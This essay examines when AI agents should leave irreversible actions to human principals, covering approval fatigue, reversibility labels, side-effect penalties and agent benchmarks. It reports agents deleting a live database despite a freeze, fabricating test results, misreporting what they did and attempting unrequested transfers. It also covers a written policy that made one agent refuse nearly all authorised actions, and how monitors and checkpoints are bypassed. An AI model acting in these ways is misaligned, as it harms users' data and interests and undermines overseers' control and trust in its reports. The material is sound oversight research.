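Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context. About 0.8 per cent of the calls looked irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way.

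The 73 per cent figure covers all the calls, almost all of which were reversible, so it doesn't show how often a human checks irreversible actions. It is also an upper bound. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. People were involved in 67 per cent of calls in the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent in the simplest.

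The sample is also limited because it comes from one provider and nearly half of it is software engineering. Anthropic could not reliably tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards. Still, if the 0.8 per cent figure is roughly right and the system can recognise irreversible actions, a principal who reviewed only those would face about one request for every 125 calls.

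Anthropic studied whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that new users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, though it acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

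Monitoring is a reasonable way to supervise edits that a programmer can undo by restoring an earlier version. It does little to protect the archive, because a deletion may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability of human oversight. It also cites Google DeepMind's work on attackers who might deliberately tire a reviewer.

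Before Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people review the agent's commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused commands. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

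If the manager caught harmful deletions as rarely as these testers did, and approved all the harmless ones, leaving the archive to her would be worth 8.1 − 3.1 × 0.864, or about 5.4, so the company would do better to delete it today. Even the testers' catch rate early in a session is only half of what she would need to make waiting worthwhile.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A reviewer with that block rate that also had the news about the archive would be worth about 7.8 if it never blocked a harmless deletion. It would still do better than the testers if it blocked up to 29 per cent of the harmless ones, so the check on a hasty AI doesn't have to be a person.

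The result is open to doubt because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that the classifier missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

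Human review is sometimes more careful than this. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a particular command, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Although some of those rejections may only be requests for changes, users still push back far more often on plans than on commands. A manager who is asked once a month whether to delete a specific archive, and is given the reasons, may therefore judge much better than someone who has already approved fifty commands that afternoon.

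Many prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to their files (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script may look routine even if the script contains harmful code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

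Prompting people less often does not guarantee that they will answer more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones, and 12 of these participants approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

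Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan cautions that the groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable, because this group's rules determined which prompts they saw.

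Based on the timesheet figures, a manager might choose just well enough. If she approved 35 per cent of harmful deletions and, like the participants who saw every prompt, refused about 6 per cent of legitimate actions, leaving the archive to her would be worth about 6.5. The comparison is loose because an unrequested deletion isn't necessarily harmful, and some participants may have been happy for the timesheet to be deleted.

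A rising approval rate may also reflect justified trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through a total of 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Reviewers also wrote about 22 per cent fewer comments per review by the end. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

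Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line of better code will also find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, so their data can't distinguish fatigue from a correct judgement that the agents had improved.

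### The price of attention

If reviewers tire, each additional request makes their answers to the others worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the paper's modelling, the second has the worse outcome, though most people would expect it to be safer. The paper includes no observations of actual reviewers.

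Suppose the manager catches 90 per cent of harmful deletions when she gets few requests and 20 per cent when she gets many. Leaving the archive to her is worth about 7.8 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. Adding many trivial approvals to her day therefore reduces the value of her decision by 2.2 on this archive alone, and the company no longer has a good reason to consult her.

Requests also delay one another. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person. An agent that finds the answer in the records can withdraw its question before she reaches it, so the company pays for interrupting her but not for her answer. An agent with other work may be right to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits.

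If the manager is available on half of all days and answers one question on each of those days, an urgent question waits two days on average when it is first in the queue and ten when it is fifth. If the company loses 1 for each day of delay, it loses 8 by putting four routine questions ahead of the urgent one. That is almost four times the 2.1 it gains by waiting a month before deciding about the archive.

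Wang and colleagues propose ordering the questions by estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, the rule's average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible. It reduced costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. However, their model assumes the person always answers correctly. A manager who answers less accurately when busy would have a stronger reason to keep the queue short than the model implies.

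### Taking back control after errors

A principal with limited attention could let the AI work alone and step in when something goes wrong. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this choice for an agent whose errors come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result.

They model the clustering of errors with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. For example, suppose an agent normally makes 0.01 errors per hour. Each error adds 0.05 per hour to that rate, and the addition halves every four hours. Just after an error the rate is six times normal, and eight hours later it is still more than twice normal.

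If an error costs 50 and supervision costs 2 an hour, the agent should normally work alone, because its expected loss is only 0.5 an hour. After an error, the expected loss rises to 3 an hour. A supervisor who can prevent all errors should then take over and hand control back about three hours later, when the expected loss has fallen to 2 an hour, the cost of supervision. This saves about 1.35 in total. If the two handovers together cost more than that, she should leave the agent alone.

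The full model by Yan and colleagues also lets the human choose how closely to check the AI's work, and assumes that checking weakens the chain of errors. In simulated projects, a policy that switched between human and AI control did better than permanent human control or permanent autonomy. Because the results are simulated and assume a costly but reliable human, they don't show that real supervisors would do as well.

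Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In two sets of recorded agent runs, Yan and colleagues predicted new errors better when they took earlier ones into account. They call this analysis exploratory. In one set, they tested the predictions on only 52 errors, and their labels for those errors were provisional.

Stepping in after an error can prevent an irreversible action only if the error is a smaller one that comes first. Yan and colleagues mention Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results, so its user had some warning. There would have been no warning if the deletion had been its first visible mistake. Yan and colleagues treat restricted permissions and separate test environments as the first line of defence.

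### Choices left to later generations

The argument for keeping options open also applies to humanity as a whole. Human extinction would prevent every later human choice, and an irreversible handover of political control to AI systems might do the same.

The argument for leaving such choices to later generations is that people today know so little. They disagree about what a good future would contain, and many societies once accepted slavery, which almost everyone now condemns. If one of those societies had been able to make its values permanent, it would have made its mistakes permanent too. Later generations may know more, and the effects of a good choice could last as long as civilisation does, so even a delay of decades might be a small loss by comparison. On this view, a person who doubts that the long-term future will be good still has a reason to prevent extinction, because later generations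 could then decide against a harmful course.

The objection to keeping an irreversible option open is that later generations may not reject it even if it is bad. Suppose humanity could begin an irreversible project, such as settling other planetary systems, that is equally likely to be worth 100 or −300. Ruling it out for ever is worth 0, and starting today is worth −100 on average. Keeping the option open is worth 50 if a later generation learns which value is correct and acts accordingly.

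Now suppose that the later generation always goes ahead with a good project, but stops a bad one only with probability *g*. Keeping the option open is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 × (1 − *g*) = 50 − 150(1 − *g*),

which is positive only if *g* is above two thirds. The proof that quasi-option value is never negative assumes a later chooser with the right aims. A later generation with poor values breaks that assumption, and the option can then be worse than nothing.

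The average quality of the later choice is also an unreliable guide to the option's value. If *g* is 0.6, the later generation chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time overall, yet the option is worth −10. Good judgement may be least common when the project is bad, which is when it is most needed. For example, cruel or indifferent leaders could make a project turn out badly and also be the reason nobody stops it.

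Even well-meaning successors may be unable to coordinate. Suppose the project is bad and 20 states can each start it alone. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. Any state that goes ahead removes the option for all the others, even though most of them would have used it well.

This is a serious objection to the assumption that more time automatically leads to better choices, but a weaker argument for making the irreversible choice now. The present generation also has poor values and rival states, and it probably knows less than its successors will. Giving the decision permanently to an AI system would be irreversible too, and the outcome would depend on whether today's developers had given the system good aims.

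People can also change the quality of the later choice. In the example, institutions that raised *g* from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the value of keeping the option open from −10 to 20. A longer delay would not raise that value if it left the same leaders in charge, with the same chance of stopping a bad project.

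## How AI agents identify and hold back irreversible actions

A company that wants to make irreversible decisions itself and delegate the rest needs a way to identify irreversible actions before an agent takes them. It can label the agent's tools, train the agent with a penalty for losing options, or trust the agent to notice. Each method deals with whether an action can be undone, but quasi-option value (QOV) also depends on what the company will learn by waiting, which is harder to build into a rule.

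### Labels for tool calls

Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions an agent takes through its tools into five classes.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
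| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act autonomously |

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Each tool is first classified by its broadest possible effect. Rules can then lower the class for narrowly defined requests, such as a read-only database query. Unrecognised calls count as R4. About 62 per cent of the tools are in R0 and 21 per cent in R4.

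A company can also lower an action's class by saving the earlier state before the agent acts. Saving a settings file takes almost no time or storage, so the agent can change it at once and restore the old version if somebody complains. This is usually better than asking a manager. A backup doesn't help with the archive, because a full copy would take up the storage that the deletion was meant to free, and it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

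The labels are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, 75 of the new ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower, partly because the review made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi also found a mistake by testing. The registry had classed saving a version in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, as restorable, but if the programmer was in the middle of merging two versions, the documented undo command lost the record of the unfinished merge.

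They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a gate based on the classes would have requested approval. In 29 of the runs, a planted attack had succeeded through an action they could identify. The gate would have requested approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a web request as a way for private data to leak. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule, so it would not help a manager who already has approval fatigue.

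The company also can't judge from the class alone whether waiting is worthwhile. Permanently deleting the archive is R4 whether the chance that somebody needs it is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and whether or not any news is coming. But at 1 per cent, the company should delete it at once.

### Penalties for lost options

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its results, some researchers have tried to design the reward to discourage irreversible actions, so that nobody has to list them all in advance. The simplest version rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that this fails when the task itself requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette already can't return to its starting state, so it loses no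 further reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

Two earlier methods measure lost options in more detail. Relative reachability penalises the agent for making any possible state harder to reach than it would have been under a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals it might have had. It penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power.

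Krakovna and colleagues instead imagine that the agent will receive another task after its current one, in the same environment. They add this reward:

*r*(*s*) = β*D*(*s*) × Σᵢ *F*(*i*)*V*ᵢ\*(*s*).

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and *V*ᵢ\*(*s*) is the most the agent could achieve on that task starting from state *s*. *V*ᵢ\*(*s*) is close to 1 if the agent could finish the task quickly and 0 if it could never finish it. β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and a small fraction before that.

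Suppose the next task will require either the archive or the space it occupies. If the agent keeps the archive, it can do either task, since it can still delete the files later, but if it deletes the archive now, it can do only the second. If we ignore the small penalty for acting later, deletion reduces the reward by β × *F*(somebody needs the files). With *F* at 0.1 and β at 31, the loss of a late deletion, the reduction is 3.1, which equals the QOV.

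The method captures this much of QOV because it averages the best result for each task, just as the value of waiting with learning averages the best choice for each situation. But it gives 3.1 only if someone supplies the right probability and loss. Krakovna and colleagues make every possible goal equally likely, which here would raise *F* to 0.5 and the penalty to 15.5. It would stay at 15.5 even if the true chance of a need were one in a thousand, in which case the company should delete at once.

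The formula also assumes that information will arrive. *V*ᵢ\* is the value of task *i* to an agent that knows task *i* is the one it has to do. If no news about the archive will ever come, QOV is zero, but the penalty is unchanged. The penalty also stays the same if the news is unreliable or arrives late.

Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its current task. If that task is to delete the archive, β will be low enough for the deletion to go ahead. The method is designed to stop an agent from destroying other things along the way, such as a neighbouring folder. It doesn't help decide whether the company should have ordered the deletion yet, which is what QOV is for.

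An agent that values future tasks may also interfere with people. If a human is about to eat some food, the agent can keep food-related tasks possible by taking it away. An agent managing the archive could similarly stop a manager from deleting the files herself. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent no credit for tasks that would have become impossible under the baseline anyway. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without chance events. In small simulated grid worlds, the agent then avoided both side effects and interference.

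The correction has a drawback when doing nothing is the irreversible choice. If the archive is on tapes that will soon be unreadable, the files will be lost by default, so the agent gets no credit for copying them. But copying them is the better choice if the company expects to learn whether anybody needs them.

Turner and colleagues' warning that an AI may keep options open for itself and not for its principal applies here too. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the extra reward as depending on the agent's "own ability to complete possible future tasks", so an agent that kept the archive but locked the manager out of it would lose none of that reward.

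### What current agents do

Most agents in use today run on language models, and companies often rely on the model to notice when it should stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested how well 17 models do this. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. The reason to stop could be a missing detail, conflicting evidence or unexpectedly high stakes. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

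Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 per cent. The average was 45.7 per cent. The models passed an average of 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should stop. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, so later ones may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that being good at completing tasks did not make a model good at stopping. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other.

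The agents in AgentAbstain were no more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved sending, deleting or otherwise altering something, and in 61.8 per cent of those that required only a report. This seems to contradict DelegationBench, where making an action irreversible sharply reduced how often models chose to act. One possible explanation is that many changes are reversible, so AgentAbstain did not strictly compare reversible with irreversible actions. Another is that the models in DelegationBench judged one proposed action in a short description, whereas those in AgentAbstain had to recognise the problem while working. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

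Some agents raised objections only after acting. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Looking for a replacement first would have taken almost no effort and kept the old booking available. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where they should have stopped, agents went ahead and then told the user they hadn't. That is worse than an openly reported mistake, because the user has no reason to try to limit the damage. Three models also tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

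An AI system can also take over a decision without using tools. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily 25 chat models leave important decisions to users. In each of 500 test messages, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision for them, gives a reason for not wanting to decide, such as stress, and promises to act on the answer. Another model grades each reply by deducting points for faults.

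The average score was 39.2 per cent. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per cent and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5. Most replies expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

A low score is not necessarily a fault in an adviser, whose job includes making recommendations. The most useful reply to someone thinking of resigning a week before a promotion decision might be a firm recommendation to wait. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against trying to maximise the scores. They tested single replies from models released in 2024 and 2025, and did not vary whether the decision was reversible or whether the user would soon know more. Still, the results suggest that calling a system an adviser does little to keep decisions with the user if she has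 asked it to decide.

### When the human is wrong about the damage

A principal can also cause an irreversible loss by complaining about work that was correct. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when somebody falsely blames their finished work for a later fault. Every scored run begins with work that is verifiably correct. The agent can find records that support the work, but the facts that would settle the question are on a system the agent can't reach. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

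In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that no replacement was available and that removal would disable secure connections. Three other models given the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

To measure harm, Mao and colleagues replayed a fixed set of later events on the state the agent left behind. For the website, the events were 60 connection attempts, which succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it. The over-correction rate is the share of runs in which at least one event failed. Among 14 models running in Claude Code, it ranged from 12.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. The stronger models had usually found the evidence supporting their own work before they damaged it. Average harm was higher when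 the accusation came from someone in authority than under any other kind of pressure, such as urgency.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with two of the models, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and permissions). The first was a written rule requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The second was a gate outside the model that blocked destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The third was the same gate, switched on only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was giving in or ignoring evidence.

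| Safeguard | Over-correction rate | Average share of later events that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Written evidence rule | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate on destructive calls | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Gate switched on by warning signs | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The gate on destructive calls holds back the irreversible step while information the agent lacks can still arrive, as the argument for waiting recommends. But neither form of the gate did much better than the written rule, so most of the benefit may come from telling the agent what counts as a good reason to destroy something.

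All the accusations in the benchmark are false, so any safeguard looks better there than it would if some were true. A gate that blocked all changes would have reduced the over-correction rate to zero. Suppose people sometimes blame the archive for a fault, and each over-correction destroys files somebody needs, for a loss of 30. At an over-correction rate of 0.3, the gate prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9 per false accusation. If it also blocked every justified deletion, for a loss of 10 each, it would be worth having only if more than about 53 per cent of the accusations were false. A real gate should do better, because a user with a justified complaint can confirm it. But a user who is sincerely mistaken can confirm too, and then the second confirmation only delays the loss.

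### Rules in words and rules in software

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, on the grounds that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that moment. It also asks Claude to avoid needless stops during long tasks, for example by making its choices reversible and continuing to work while it waits for an answer. This is close to the economic argument, in which the losses from delay are also weighed against what the delay preserves. OpenAI instead relied on fixed categories for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences and watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declined some high-risk tasks.

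The experts from companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The experts also want whoever controls the agent's working environment to be responsible for reversing its effects where necessary, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done.

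They suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for frequent, reversible actions, where someone can notice and correct mistakes. A good record on those is weak evidence of how the agent will handle irreversible actions, which are rare. If only 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, the agent would need about 11,500 actions to accumulate the 92 clean cases that the company needed before trusting the AI with one kind of archive, and those cases might not all involve that kind.

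A rule can also fail because the agent applies it badly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared an agent with no special instructions, one with a written policy on when to pause, and one whose tool calls had to pass a checkpoint in the surrounding software. The checkpoint checks for missing details and unconfirmed facts, and uses a separate model to judge whether the user has authorised that specific action. They ran 120 scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had clearly authorised the action.

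The table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column applies the same rates to the archive, assuming the company waits for the news and authorises deletion only if nobody needs the files.

| Arrangement | Paused when it should | Acted when authorised | Value for the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 61.7% | 29.2% | 1.2 |
| Written policy | 75.8% | 8.3% | −0.1 |
| Checkpoint | 90.0% | 79.2% | 6.1 |

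With the written policy, the agent paused more often but also refused almost everything the user had approved, so the company would have done slightly better to keep the archive for ever. Even the checkpoint is worth barely more than the 6 from deleting today, because the agent still fails to carry out one in five authorised deletions. Other models reacted differently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out more authorised actions when it had the written policy. With only 24 authorised scenarios, each one changes the rate by about 4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

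Because the checkpoint runs outside the model, a hostile message in a web page can't remove it, even if the message causes the model to ignore its instructions. These scenarios did not test this advantage. The checkpoint covers only tools that the company has connected to it, and somebody has to write a policy for each one.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

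The case supports most of the five premises of the argument for leaving irreversible choices to the principal. The deletion could have waited, since a freeze was in force and nothing depended on making the change that day. Lemkin would probably have answered well if asked, because he knew the data was live and wanted to keep it. The case also confirms the premise that an AI system with the power to act may not consult its principal as she would wish.

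This case had little to do with useful information arriving during a delay. Lemkin had already made his decision and told the agent. Asking him would have been valuable because, as in the off-switch models, the human already knew something relevant. QOV would have mattered only if he had been waiting to find out whether he needed the records.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. If he had believed it, a mistake that was partly reversible might have become permanent. This is a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of whether its own actions are reversible. A company can check whether its data can be restored by testing its backups before it gives an agent access.

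All five premises assume that the principal really has the authority she is supposed to keep, and in practice this assumption failed. Lemkin had reserved the decision for himself in words, but the agent still had the access to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent confined to a development database can't delete live records, even if it ignores a freeze or fails to recognise that a deletion is permanent.
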